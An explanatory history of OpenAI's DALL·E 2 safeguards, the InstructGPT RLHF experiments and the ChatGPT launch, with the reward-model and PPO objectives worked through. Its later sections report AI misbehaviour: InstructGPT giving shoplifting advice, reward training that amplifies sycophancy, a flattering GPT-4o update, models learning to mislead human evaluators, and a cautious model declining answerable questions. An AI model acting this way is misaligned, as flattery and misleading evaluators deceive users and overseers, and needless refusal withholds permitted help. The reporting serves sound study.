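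| DALL·E 2 | Biased images of people | Technique to vary race and gender | From July 2022, with no announced end |
| DALL·E 2 | Violent and sexual images | Filtered training data | Permanent in the trained model |
| DALL·E 2 | Violent and sexual images | Filters on prompts and uploads | Tightened as access widened |
| DALL·E 2 | Copies of training images | Removal of near-duplicates | Permanent in the trained model |

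Within six months, OpenAI lifted most limits on who could use DALL·E 2 and what they could do with faces. The measures that lasted were mostly technical ones, which cost little to run and did not deter customers.

### Conditions on a release

The documents on DALL·E 2 are good evidence that safety staff could attach conditions to a release. OpenAI paid for outside testing, discarded training data and kept a popular product from the public for months. None of the documents shows that safety staff could have stopped the release, or that anyone asked them whether it should go ahead. Later reporting describes quarrels inside the company over DALL·E 2, but the system card and the announcements don't mention them.

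Miles Brundage, then head of policy research, gave Vox two reasons for the preview. One was that OpenAI could not predict every problem and would learn from real users. The other was that some researchers were eager to release DALL·E 2 because "they were seeing that others were catching up". The second reason did not flatter the company, so he had no obvious motive to invent it.

The system card acknowledged that the preview could lead others to invest more in similar technology, even if it did no direct harm. Filters and waiting lists could not reduce that risk. OpenAI could have avoided it only by not showing DALL·E 2 to the public.

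## The InstructGPT experiments

The Codex researchers had suggested training on people's judgments as a remedy for bad code, and OpenAI's alignment team was already doing this with GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the resulting models, called InstructGPT. Ryan Lowe and Jan Leike of the alignment team led the project. Their co-authors included Sandhini Agarwal of the policy team and Peter Welinder, who had helped announce the API. The paper came out in March 2022, after OpenAI had made a version of InstructGPT the default model for its customers.

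As a base model, GPT-3 often continued a prompt instead of following its instructions. When the researchers gave it a recipe for stuffed zucchini and asked for a shopping list, it replied with a plausible next line of the recipe, an instruction to bake the dish for 20 to 25 minutes. InstructGPT repeated the baking instruction and then wrote a list, though it made up some of the quantities. The team wanted models that were helpful, honest (they should not fabricate or mislead) and harmless.

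### The labellers and the prompts

The researchers hired about 40 contractors, or labellers, through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI. They chose people who mostly agreed with them about which texts were sensitive and which answers were better, and who wrote good answers to delicate questions. Of the 19 labellers who later filled in an anonymous survey, about three-quarters were under 35. The largest national groups among them were Filipinos and Bangladeshis, at 22% each, followed by Americans at 17%. The researchers wrote the labellers' instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room, so the labellers' judgments partly reflected the researchers' own.

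Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers. In January 2021 OpenAI had put an early InstructGPT model on the Playground, the API's testing page, with a notice that it might train future models on what people typed there. The researchers took customer prompts only from the Playground, not from live products, because informed consent was easier to get there. They removed personal information and used at most about 200 prompts from any one customer. Customers had seldom given the original GPT-3 plain instructions, so to train the early InstructGPT model, labellers wrote prompts, basing some on the uses that people had described when they applied for the API.

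According to the labellers, nearly half of the customers' prompts asked for writing, such as a story or an advertisement. Another 12% were general questions and 11% asked for ideas. About 96% of the data was in English. The researchers tested the finished models on prompts from customers whose data they had not used in training.

### Three steps of training

In reinforcement learning, a program tries things, receives a score for each attempt, and adjusts itself to score higher. Researchers had first used human feedback as the source of the score for simulated robots and Atari games, and later for summarising text. The InstructGPT team applied the same method to almost anything a customer might ask, in three steps:

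1. Labellers wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. Labellers had also written almost nine-tenths of these prompts.
2. The models produced several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, four-fifths of them from customers, and labellers ranked the answers from best to worst. The researchers used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer.
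3. The fine-tuned model from the first step answered prompts from a set of about 31,000, all from customers. The reward model scored each answer, and the training software adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

The third step used 256,000 answers, far too many for 40 people to judge carefully, so the reward model scored them instead.

### How the reward model learned

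The reward model reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Labellers ranked between four and nine answers at a time. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so one ranking provided many comparisons. The researchers trained the reward model to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

loss(*θ*) = −(1/*N*) × E[log *σ*(*r*(*x*, *w*) − *r*(*x*, *l*))]

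Here *θ* stands for the reward model's parameters, *x* for the prompt, *w* for the answer the labeller preferred and *l* for the other answer. The reward model's scores for the two answers are *r*(*x*, *w*) and *r*(*x*, *l*). A ranking of *K* answers contains *N* = *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs, and E means an average over the labellers' comparisons. The function *σ*(*t*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᵗ) turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1, and log is the natural logarithm.

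Suppose a labeller prefers a proper shopping list to the baking instruction, and the reward model scores the list 1.5 and the instruction 0.5. The difference is 1, and *σ*(1) is about 0.73, so the model in effect predicts a 73% chance that a person would prefer the list. The loss for this pair is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the scores were reversed, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the loss, which here means widening the gap in favour of the list. With a gap of 2, the loss would fall to 0.13.

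Only the difference between two scores matters, so adding ten to both would change nothing. The researchers set the zero point by shifting the scores so that the labellers' own written answers averaged zero.

OpenAI's researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in all the experiments, because training one with 175 billion was sometimes unstable. To check whether the model had learned only the preferences of the labellers it was trained on, they divided the labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups' choices and tested them on the fifth's. The reward models predicted 69.6% of the new group's choices correctly, compared with 72.4% for labellers whose choices they had learned from. The labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

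### What the final step maximised

In the third step the researchers used an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO), which improves a model through many small updates. It tried to make this quantity as large as possible:

objective(*φ*) = E[*r*(*x*, *y*) − *β* log(*π*(*y* | *x*) / *π*₀(*y* | *x*))] + *γ* E[log *π*(*z*)]

Here *φ* stands for the parameters of the language model being trained, and *π*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that this model gives answer *y* to prompt *x*. Similarly, *π*₀(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the fine-tuned model from the first step gives the same answer. The first E is an average over prompts and the model's answers to them, and the second is an average over passages *z* from the text on which OpenAI originally trained GPT-3. The numbers *β* and *γ* set the weight of each part, and the researchers settled on 0.02 and 27.8.

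The reward *r*(*x*, *y*) moves the model towards answers that people would probably like. The *β* term penalises it for moving away from the fine-tuned model. This penalty is included because the reward model predicts human preferences imperfectly, and a language model that is optimised too strongly for its scores may produce answers that score well but that no labeller would want.

Suppose that an answer of 200 tokens earns a reward of 1.5. If the new model considers each token 1.05 times as likely as the old model did, the logarithm of the ratio for the whole answer is about 9.8. Multiplying this by 0.02 gives a penalty of about 0.2, which leaves a net reward of about 1.3. If each token has become 1.65 times as likely, the penalty is about 2 and the net reward falls to about −0.5. Labellers gave poor ratings both to models trained with no penalty and to models trained with a penalty 100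 times as heavy.

The *γ* term rewards the model for continuing to predict ordinary text well. The researchers added it after early versions did worse than GPT-3 on standard tests.

### Which answers the labellers preferred

The researchers trained versions of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. They compared these models with GPT-3 on its own and with GPT-3 given an opening passage meant to make it follow instructions. Two of the researchers each spent an hour experimenting with GPT-3 to find a good passage, and the team used the one that led to the highest reward model score. The other baselines were GPT-3 fine-tuned only on the labellers' written answers, and GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN and T0, two public collections of academic language tasks phrased as instructions.

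Labellers preferred the answers of the smallest InstructGPT model to those of the largest GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of comparisons (±3 points), and to that GPT-3 with the opening passage in 71% (±4 points). The opening passage therefore closed part of the gap, so some of GPT-3's poor results came from customers not knowing how to prompt it. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which announced the new default model, similarly describes the training as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had.

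OpenAI was judging its own work, using labellers it had trained and prompts that people had written for InstructGPT. Both the labellers and the prompts could have biased the result, so the researchers tested for each. They hired other labellers who had produced none of the training data and had not taken the screening test, and this group preferred InstructGPT about as often. They also repeated the comparison with prompts that customers had sent to the original GPT-3, and the results barely changed. The preference is about as well established as a company could make it without outside evaluators.

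InstructGPT also beat the model fine-tuned on FLAN in 78% of comparisons and the one fine-tuned on T0 in 79%. Academic collections like these contain many tasks that a computer can mark, such as sorting texts into categories or answering questions, but such tasks made up only about 18% of what customers wanted. *Lessons learned*, written by eight employees, made a similar complaint about academic tests of harm.

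The model could sometimes follow kinds of instructions that were rare in its training. When asked for a story in French about a time-travelling frog, it wrote one, whereas GPT-3 responded with more writing assignments. It also answered questions about computer code. When asked for the frog story in Swedish, it wrote one mostly in English.

### Truthfulness

Some customers' tasks, such as summarising an article, require an answer based only on the text supplied. On these tasks, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of its answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3. This was a large improvement, but InstructGPT's answers still needed checking.

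The evidence is less clear from TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Automatic marking rated 25% of the largest GPT-3's answers as both true and informative, compared with 69% of the largest InstructGPT's. But two of the test's creators, Stephanie Lin and Owain Evans, pointed out that the automatic marking exaggerated the gains. When people marked the answers, Ouyang and colleagues described the improvement as "small but significant". They wrote in March 2022 that InstructGPT gave true and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, but in the NeurIPS version later that year they wrote only that it did so "more often".

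The one exception to the improvement was the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT, which did slightly worse on TruthfulQA than a GPT-3 of the same size. Labellers still preferred this model's answers to those of the full GPT-3, so people could like a model's answers better even if it had not become more truthful.

### Toxicity and bias

To measure toxicity, the researchers gave the models 5,000 sentence openings, many of them offensive, and had software rate how rude or disrespectful the continuations were. To measure bias, they used pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as whether a mechanic who has finished a repair is "he" or "she". The score is 1 if a model has no preference between the two sentences and 0 if it is certain of one. The table gives the results for the largest models.

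| Test | Added instruction | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (lower is better) | None | 0.231 | 0.234 |
| Toxicity | Be respectful | 0.233 | 0.196 |
| Toxicity | Be as biased and offensive as possible | 0.285 | 0.400 |
| Gender bias, Winogender (higher is better) | None | 0.735 | 0.737 |
| Gender bias, Winogender | Be respectful | 0.796 | 0.696 |
| Stereotypes, CrowS-Pairs (higher is better) | None | 0.410 | 0.413 |
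| Stereotypes, CrowS-Pairs | Be respectful | 0.362 | 0.243 |

Ouyang and colleagues reported that InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when told to be respectful. Without that instruction it was no better than GPT-3, and when asked for offensive text it was much worse. The training had made the model more likely to follow instructions, so whether it reduced harm depended on what users asked for.

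InstructGPT showed no improvement over GPT-3 on bias. It scored worse when the researchers told it to be respectful, but this is hard to interpret because the score measures how sure a model is of its choice, not whether the choice follows a stereotype. The researchers thought the instruction had only made the model more certain. They also looked for sexual and violent content, abuse and slurs in answers to customers' prompts. OpenAI reported that both models rarely produced such content, with no significant difference between them.

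### The alignment tax

The first versions trained with reinforcement learning did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests of language ability. Researchers use the term "alignment tax" for performance lost in making a model behave as people intend. The InstructGPT team worried that if a safer model was worse at the tasks people cared about, they might choose a less safe one.

The researchers remedied this with the last part of the objective, which also trained the model on GPT-3's original training text during reinforcement learning. They used eight passages for every answer that the reward model scored. The table shows scores out of 100 for the largest models, with no worked examples in the prompt.

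| Test | GPT-3 | Without original text | With original text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage (SQuADv2) | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| Questions that need reasoning about a passage (DROP) | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English translation | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

Mixing in the original text recovered most of the loss on SQuADv2 and translation and turned a small loss on HellaSwag into a gain, but it did little for DROP. GPT-3 fine-tuned on written answers alone scored only 15.8 on DROP, so reinforcement learning was probably not the main cause of the loss there. When the prompt included worked examples, the final model matched GPT-3 on SQuADv2 and came within two points of it on DROP. Increasing the *β* penalty instead of mixing in the original text did not restore the scores, even at 100 times the usual size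 in a trial on the smallest model.

Labellers rated the models about equally whether or not the fine-tuning included text from GPT-3's original training data. Including that text roughly doubled the training time, however, and the researchers warned that it might bring back undesirable behaviour because much of it was toxic.

InstructGPT was cheap to make compared with GPT-3. Training GPT-3 had taken 3,640 petaflop/s-days, each equal to a quadrillion calculations a second for a whole day. Fine-tuning the largest model on written answers took 4.9, and training the largest InstructGPT took 60, about 1.6% of the GPT-3 figure. These figures leave out the labellers' pay, which OpenAI's researchers did not publish, though they said collecting the data cost a fraction of what OpenAI had spent on GPT-3. They concluded that, for the tasks OpenAI's customers had, spending more on alignment was a better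 investment than training a larger model.

With this argument, the alignment team could offer a measure that improved the product at little expense, which safety staff had rarely been able to do. Because OpenAI benefited and had to give up little, InstructGPT is weak evidence of how much the company would have given up for safety.

### Helpfulness came first

The researchers told the labellers to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing the training data. They reversed the order for the final evaluations because truthfulness and harmlessness were what they "really care about". They had not trained the model to refuse requests, partly because the right answer depends on the setting. Someone who asks for abusive text may want to harass a neighbour or to build a filter against harassment. The researchers also feared that a model trained to refuse would turn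 down innocent requests.

The researchers asked GPT-3 and InstructGPT how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. GPT-3 replied with more questions, including how to get away with murder, and gave no usable advice. InstructGPT suggested choosing a quiet part of the shop, hiding goods in clothing, switching bar codes and bribing an employee. The researchers called this tendency to follow harmful instructions perhaps the greatest limitation of their models, and OpenAI wrote that getting a model to refuse reliably was still an open research problem. OpenAI promised to keep reviewing applications, filtering content and monitoring for misuse, but nine months later it stopped requiring applications to be approved before launch.

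A model could earn high preference scores by being useful while still behaving badly in the rare cases that worried safety staff, because only about 7% of the prompts in the labellers' training rankings contained sensitive content. Early in the project, labellers also marked whether answers were potentially harmful. The researchers dropped this question because it required too much guesswork about how people would use the text. They asked about narrower things instead, such as whether an answer contained violence or was inappropriate for a customer assistant.

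### Whose preferences the models learned

OpenAI trained InstructGPT on the preferences of a few dozen labellers, who worked under its researchers' guidance and ranked responses to requests from existing API users. For most of the project, OpenAI was still admitting customers from a waiting list that began with names supplied by its own employees. People affected by a model's output, such as the targets of a harassment campaign, took no part in the ranking. To save money, the researchers had only one labeller judge most comparisons, so they could not see where labellers would have disagreed. They acknowledged that the average preference may be the wrong guide when a text concerns a minority.

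The paper's figures also apply only loosely to the models that customers received. OpenAI said in a footnote that it had trained its API models on the same feedback but with a "similar but slightly different" method. It later explained that it had fine-tuned them on written demonstrations and on answers that labellers had given top marks, without the reinforcement learning described in the paper. OpenAI did use reinforcement learning for ChatGPT.

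### Later findings on training for approval

Two of InstructGPT's faults suggested a deeper problem with learning from human approval. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that nobody could accurately predict the result. The researchers suspected that they had caused this by telling labellers to reward humility, which led the reward model to score hedged answers more highly. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT cited "some experts" on the benefits. The researchers attributed this to having too few training prompts with false premises.

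Later research found that human approval can encourage a model to agree with its users. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites an analysis of preference data from Anthropic, in which agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people chose. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved that if a reward model on average scores agreement with a false belief above correction, even light training on its scores makes a language model agree more often. OpenAI encountered the problem with GPT-4o and in April 2025 withdrew an update that flattered users excessively, as *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts.

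*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that training on an imperfect reward also taught models to persuade human evaluators even when the models were wrong. Models rewarded directly for correctness gave more correct answers, but people's approval of them rose only slightly or fell.

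## InstructGPT as the default model

OpenAI's researchers knew in January 2022 that InstructGPT sometimes invented facts and would give advice on shoplifting, but they thought it was much better than GPT-3. On 27 January, OpenAI announced that InstructGPT models were now the default on its API. Ryan Lowe and Jan Leike of the alignment team wrote the announcement and described the change as the first time OpenAI had applied its alignment research to its product.

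### From research project to default

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Paul Christiano (2023) described the research that preceded the product. He first wrote about the approach in 2015 and joined OpenAI full-time in 2017. He considered testing it with feedback generated by software, but his manager, Dario Amodei, convinced him that feedback from real people would be more compelling. In 2018 a colleague, Geoffrey Irving, started a larger team to try the method on language models. Christiano took over when Irving left for DeepMind, and the team improved the method until it seemed ready for use in a product. Some members then began that work, eventually under Lowe. Christiano left at the start of 2021, and Leike succeeded him.

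If Christiano's account is right, safety researchers brought their own method to the product. No one has shown that they had as large a role in the API, which in Cameron's account no safety employee proposed. Christiano was proud of the work, which may have colored his account, but Ouyang and colleagues also called InstructGPT a joint project of the alignment team.

Customers could first try an InstructGPT model on the Playground in January 2021. OpenAI kept InstructGPT in beta for about a year and, before the wider release, tested whether the new models were less safe than GPT-3 in any respect.

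About half of the API's traffic already went through InstructGPT by the time of the announcement, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls out new text-generating models that it claims are less toxic*. The share of customers who had switched may have been different, since a few large customers can account for much of an API's traffic. Still, those who had switched did so while GPT-3 was the default, so OpenAI was partly following its customers when it changed the default to InstructGPT.

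### What changed for customers

The new default mainly affected customers who didn't choose a model themselves, since they now got one trained to follow instructions. *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”* (Kahn, 2022), published in Fortune, reported that customers who preferred GPT-3 could still select it.

Leike's example was a request to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old. GPT-3 was likely to respond with similar requests about other subjects, while InstructGPT answered that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back to Earth.

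Customers of the original GPT-3 had to know prompting tricks that the new default made unnecessary. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models*, found that the largest GPT-3 often failed to give a usable answer on standard language tasks when they removed the word "Answer" from the end of the prompt.

Some customers had good reason to stay with a base model, though. A developer who puts worked examples in the prompt has already shown the model what to do, and fine-tuning can then make the results worse. In one test, Ye and colleagues had models judge what laptop reviewers thought of particular features. With three worked examples, a later base model got about 97% right, while the InstructGPT model built on it got about 85%. The researchers tried the base model on only 100 reviews, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but they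 found the InstructGPT model no better on most of their other tasks either.

Base models remained available long after 2022, but as a minority option. OpenAI offers *davinci-002* as a replacement for the original GPT-3 models. Like them, it is not trained to follow instructions, and OpenAI advises most customers to use something else.

### The reasons OpenAI gave

In the announcement, Lowe and Leike presented the change as an improvement in both safety and usefulness. Miles Brundage, Leike and six colleagues wrote in OpenAI's *Lessons learned* in March 2022 that InstructGPT was "not originally motivated by commercial considerations" and was meant to make progress on long-term alignment problems. Developers nevertheless "overwhelmingly" preferred it to GPT-3. It stuck to the task, and because it needed fewer examples, customers had more room in the prompt for their own text.

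The claim about motive is believable, since Christiano had proposed the approach about five years before OpenAI had anything to sell, and the early experiments used simulated robots and video games. But OpenAI could have had a different motive for putting the result into its product, and by January 2022 the company had plenty of evidence that customers wanted it.

The eight employees also warned that safety and commercial value would not always go together. More powerful systems may take longer to test and align, and a company that waits will miss chances to make money. A customer's interests can also conflict with the public's. Fully automated copywriting, for example, may help the people who publish the text while filling the internet with poor information. OpenAI had not had to make either choice with InstructGPT.

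Leike was candid with reporters about the risks of an obedient model. He told Kahn that someone could easily teach it to be more racist or sexist. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions*, he said the risk of people using it for disinformation showed the need for guardrails.

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, told VentureBeat that "from a simple market perspective" the safer, more aligned models were doing much better. He expected further alignment work to keep making the company's systems more capable. He meant this as good news, but critics of the research later made much the same observation as a complaint.

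### The models customers received

The announcement was mostly about RLHF, and only the footnote about a "slightly different" training method showed that OpenAI had trained the API models differently. The company explained the difference in late 2022 in its "Model index for researchers", a web page it has since removed. Ye and colleagues used the index to describe how the models were related. Scale, which supplied OpenAI with human feedback, gives the same account of the last two models in *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?*. The table covers the largest model of each generation.

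| Model | When customers got it | Built on | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci (GPT-3) | June 2020 | – | None |
| First InstructGPT | January 2021 | GPT-3 | Imitating written answers |
| text-davinci-001 | Default from January 2022 | davinci | Imitating written answers and top-rated model answers |
| text-davinci-002 | Later in 2022 | code-davinci-002, a newer model trained on text and code | Same as text-davinci-001 |
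| text-davinci-003 | 28 November 2022 | text-davinci-002 | Reinforcement learning with a reward model |

OpenAI called the method behind text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 FeedME, short for "Feedback Made Easy". The top-rated answers used in training were those that labellers had given seven out of seven for overall quality. FeedME trains a model only on good answers, whereas in reinforcement learning the model also learns from its bad answers, because the reward model gives them low scores.

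The default model of January 2022 therefore relied on human feedback but did not use the reinforcement learning that made the InstructGPT paper famous. Among the largest models, text-davinci-003 was the first available to API customers that used this method. OpenAI released it two days before ChatGPT.

Hardly anyone outside the company noticed. Connor Leahy of EleutherAI told VentureBeat that InstructGPT was one of the first applications of RLHF to "an actual consumer-facing thing". Kahn wrote that InstructGPT had about 1.5 billion parameters, though the largest model on the API was a version of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The pseudonymous researcher Janus spent months discussing with dozens of people why RLHF had made text-davinci-002 assign such oddly high probabilities to particular answers. In *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), Janus reported learning that the model had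 not been trained with RLHF, and apologised for spreading the mistake.

The difference may have been smaller than the labels imply. Asked which models had produced the top-rated answers used in FeedME, Leike replied that they came from a mix of previously trained models, with probably very few from base models. He did not specify how OpenAI had trained those earlier models. If some had been trained with reinforcement learning, text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 would have picked up some of its effects by imitating their answers.

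In February 2025 a forum post, *OpenAI lied about SFT vs RLHF*, accused the company of deceiving readers for ten months of 2022 (SFT, supervised fine-tuning, is training by imitation). Someone replied that OpenAI had not explicitly lied, but that it was easy to get the wrong idea and OpenAI as an organisation had done little to correct it. The reply seems fair, because OpenAI did disclose that the methods differed, in a footnote to the sentence about the default model. But readers had to find the footnote and then guess that "slightly different" meant leaving out the main technique in the announcement.

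### Christiano's defence of the research

Some people who worry about advanced AI think RLHF did more harm than good, because it made language models easier to sell and so drew more companies and money into building them. Christiano, who had by then founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, replied to them in his 2023 post.

He argued that researchers need a basic solution before they can work on harder problems. Most plausible ways of aligning AI involve people judging what a system does and training it on their judgments. Before 2017, most of the machine learning researchers he talked to thought this was too expensive to be practical, so they took little interest in how it might fail. Once the method worked, researchers could study those failures in real systems. It is also the basis for more ambitious proposals such as debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a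 human judge.

Christiano gave several answers to the worry about competition:

- RLHF did not yet matter much to companies' profits, because imitating good answers worked nearly as well.
- As it became more valuable, other people would have developed it anyway.
- Safety researchers were a small fraction of the field and were not trying to speed it up, so they probably contributed little to its overall pace.
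- If companies had avoided RLHF, people would have underestimated AI for longer, and progress would have been more abrupt once they realised their mistake.

He compared keeping AI awkward to use with opposing improvements to the tax code so that people will resent taxes more. His "wild" guess was that his work at OpenAI, including early language model training, had made powerful AI arrive perhaps a few days sooner.

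He did not defend all work on RLHF, and he conceded two points to his critics. The follow-up work he had hoped for, such as debate, needed models about a hundred times larger than he had expected, so researchers could have waited. He also thought the case against safety-minded people helping to train large language models at all was stronger than the case against their work on RLHF. This criticism would apply to Dario Amodei, who led the building of GPT-3 while running safety teams.

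### How much did RLHF matter to competition?

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected in the comments that ChatGPT had just become a huge success and that RLHF was almost the only thing separating it from GPT-3. He guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment, partly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft, and he attributed at least half of this to RLHF. Christiano thought it mattered more that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly with ordinary users and made it easy to try, and that the public had not realised how far language models had come. He thought a chatbot trained to imitate good conversations would have had a similar effect.

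In about 73% of comparisons run by Ouyang and colleagues, labellers preferred the model trained with reinforcement learning to one trained only to imitate written answers. FeedME, which added top-rated answers to the training data, may have closed some of this large gap. However, Ye and colleagues found text-davinci-003 about level with text-davinci-002 on most language tasks and worse on two of them.

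Scale compared the same two models on labelling 250 Yelp reviews as positive, negative or neutral. With four worked examples, text-davinci-003 got 87.2% right and its predecessor 91.6%. Without examples, the newer model's accuracy was more than 30% higher. It was also much better at rhyme but wordier, averaging 42 words when asked for a one-sentence summary, compared with its predecessor's 23. Scale had a commercial interest in showing that human feedback worked, and other changes to the newer model may explain part of the difference. Even so, Scale's results help explain the disagreement. Reinforcement learning seems to have added little for developers who knew how to prompt a model and more for people who simply typed a question, the group ChatGPT was meant for.

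Habryka also argued that RLHF gave a company finer control over what a chatbot avoided, which mattered because offensive replies had ruined earlier chatbots. He pointed to Sydney, the Bing chatbot that Microsoft launched in early 2023, which appeared to have had no RLHF and behaved so badly that he considered it commercially unviable. Another commenter replied that Microsoft had probably just trained it poorly, because it repeated itself in ways that even text-davinci-002 did not. Nobody in the exchange knew how Microsoft had trained Sydney, so the example cannot settle their disagreement.

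The two men ended up closer than they began. Habryka put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, which made his $10 billion an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano accepted that as possible and guessed that the increase would bring AGI forward by a week or two. He estimated that without the ChatGPT release AGI would arrive 1 to 4 weeks later, while Habryka thought the effect was more like 8 to 16 weeks. These estimates rest on other guesses and leave out much of what worried Habryka, who thought that a race between two huge companies would make AI harder to regulate.

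Their argument was mostly about ChatGPT. It counts less against the January 2022 decision, because the default model did not use reinforcement learning. That decision still helped indirectly to prepare for ChatGPT. OpenAI had developed RLHF using prompts that customers submitted to early InstructGPT models on the Playground, and the new default gave the company experience of selling a model that followed instructions.

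### Would commerce have produced the same result?

Customers would probably have had an instruction-following model fairly soon even without the alignment team. They clearly wanted one, and FeedME was simple enough for any company with some contractors and a stock of real requests to use. Other researchers were already close: a team at Google published FLAN in September 2021, eight months after OpenAI's first InstructGPT model reached customers, and another group published T0 a month after FLAN. Both teams mainly wanted to test whether training a model on their academic tasks would improve its performance on unfamiliar ones. Labellers much preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of models trained on the FLAN or T0 data, but a company selling such a model would have had good reason to find out why.

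It is harder to say when reinforcement learning would have arrived. Habryka pointed out that besides OpenAI, only Anthropic had built the systems for it, and that many of Anthropic's people had come from OpenAI. Christiano replied that John Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist who he believed led the team that built ChatGPT, would have done this or something equally good anyway. Habryka did not think this showed what would have happened from commercial motives alone, since Schulman also cared about safety and might have listened to an argument that the work was harmful.

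Another commenter argued that Christiano's work on RLHF either made no difference, because others would have developed it anyway, or did harm by advancing capabilities. Christiano replied that doing something sooner and in a different way does make a difference, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. His reply is reasonable, but if timing matters, critics can count the earlier commercial gains against him just as he counts the earlier safety research in his favour.

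The alignment team could have affected what the model learned as well as when it came out. Its researchers cared about truthfulness and harm, which a purely commercial team might have paid less attention to. But they told the labellers producing the training data to put helpfulness first, which a product manager would also have wanted.

In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, Leike said that RLHF, though popular at the time, would not scale to systems much smarter than people, because it relies on people to tell good answers from bad. RLHF trains a system to avoid mistakes that humans would find, but he wanted a system that avoided anything it knew to be a mistake.

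The change of default lasted as a product decision, and companies kept training their models to follow instructions. Their methods changed, however. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes a move from InstructGPT's three steps, first to rewards for answers that a computer can check and then to large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning.

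## The ChatGPT launch as its makers describe it

OpenAI had left reinforcement learning out of the InstructGPT model that it made the default in January 2022. Ten months later it used the full method, including reinforcement learning, to train a chatbot for the general public. OpenAI (2022) introduced ChatGPT on 30 November in a short post that described its training, limitations and safeguards but not how the company had decided to release it. People who built or ran the product have since explained much of that decision, but they spoke after ChatGPT had succeeded, and most still worked for OpenAI.

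*The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023), published in MIT Technology Review, is one of the earliest accounts of the launch and the most useful for judging the role of safety staff. It draws on interviews with four OpenAI employees: John Schulman, a co-founder who led the team behind ChatGPT; Liam Fedus, a researcher; Jan Leike, who led the alignment team; and Sandhini Agarwal, a member of the policy team. Neither Leike nor Agarwal described any objection to the launch.

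### A GPT-3.5 model trained on conversations

ChatGPT started as a model from the GPT-3.5 series, the successors to GPT-3. That model finished training in early 2022, and OpenAI then trained it further in the same three steps as InstructGPT, but with conversations. For the written examples, trainers played both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model, and OpenAI mixed these dialogues with the InstructGPT data. For the rankings, it picked messages at random from trainers' chats with the model and generated several alternatives to each. It repeated the process several times.

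The people ranking replies also had new criteria. Leike told Heaven that the chatbot was supposed to ask follow-up questions when a request was unclear, make clear that it was an AI, avoid claiming abilities it lacked, and decline tasks it should not do. The InstructGPT researchers had chosen not to train their model to refuse. Nobody told ChatGPT to begin sentences with "As a language model trained by OpenAI", but raters ranked such replies highly. Agarwal thought the raters had begun to reward whatever they considered good practice, as well as the listed criteria.

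The training only partly worked. In the launch post, OpenAI said that ChatGPT usually guessed what an ambiguous question meant instead of asking, and that it was long-winded, partly because trainers preferred answers that looked comprehensive. Its worst fault was stating falsehoods convincingly, which OpenAI found hard to fix for three reasons. Reinforcement learning had no source of truth to check answers against. A model trained to be more cautious declined questions it could have answered correctly. Trainers also wrote their examples from their own knowledge, which could include facts the model had not learned. If an example gives the date of a battle that the model has never learned, the model may learn to supply dates even when it has not learned the correct ones.

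Apart from the conversational training, little about ChatGPT was new. Schulman said it scored about the same as its predecessors on standard tests but was easier to use, and Leike said the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Schulman said that putting a chat window on the instruction-following model OpenAI released just before ChatGPT would have come "decently close", though that model was less reliable about facts and its own limits. In Popular Science's *Is ChatGPT groundbreaking?*, Yann LeCun, the chief AI scientist at the rival company Meta, called the underlying techniques "not particularly innovative".

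### From prototype to launch

Accounts of ChatGPT's origin differ. The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024), based on interviews with Fedus and three colleagues, traces it to WebGPT, a December 2021 project that searched the internet and wrote answers. Staff took the idea of a conversational interface from WebGPT and used it for GPT-3.5. Business Insider, citing the New York Times, reported that the interface came from a demonstration for Bill Gates earlier in 2022.

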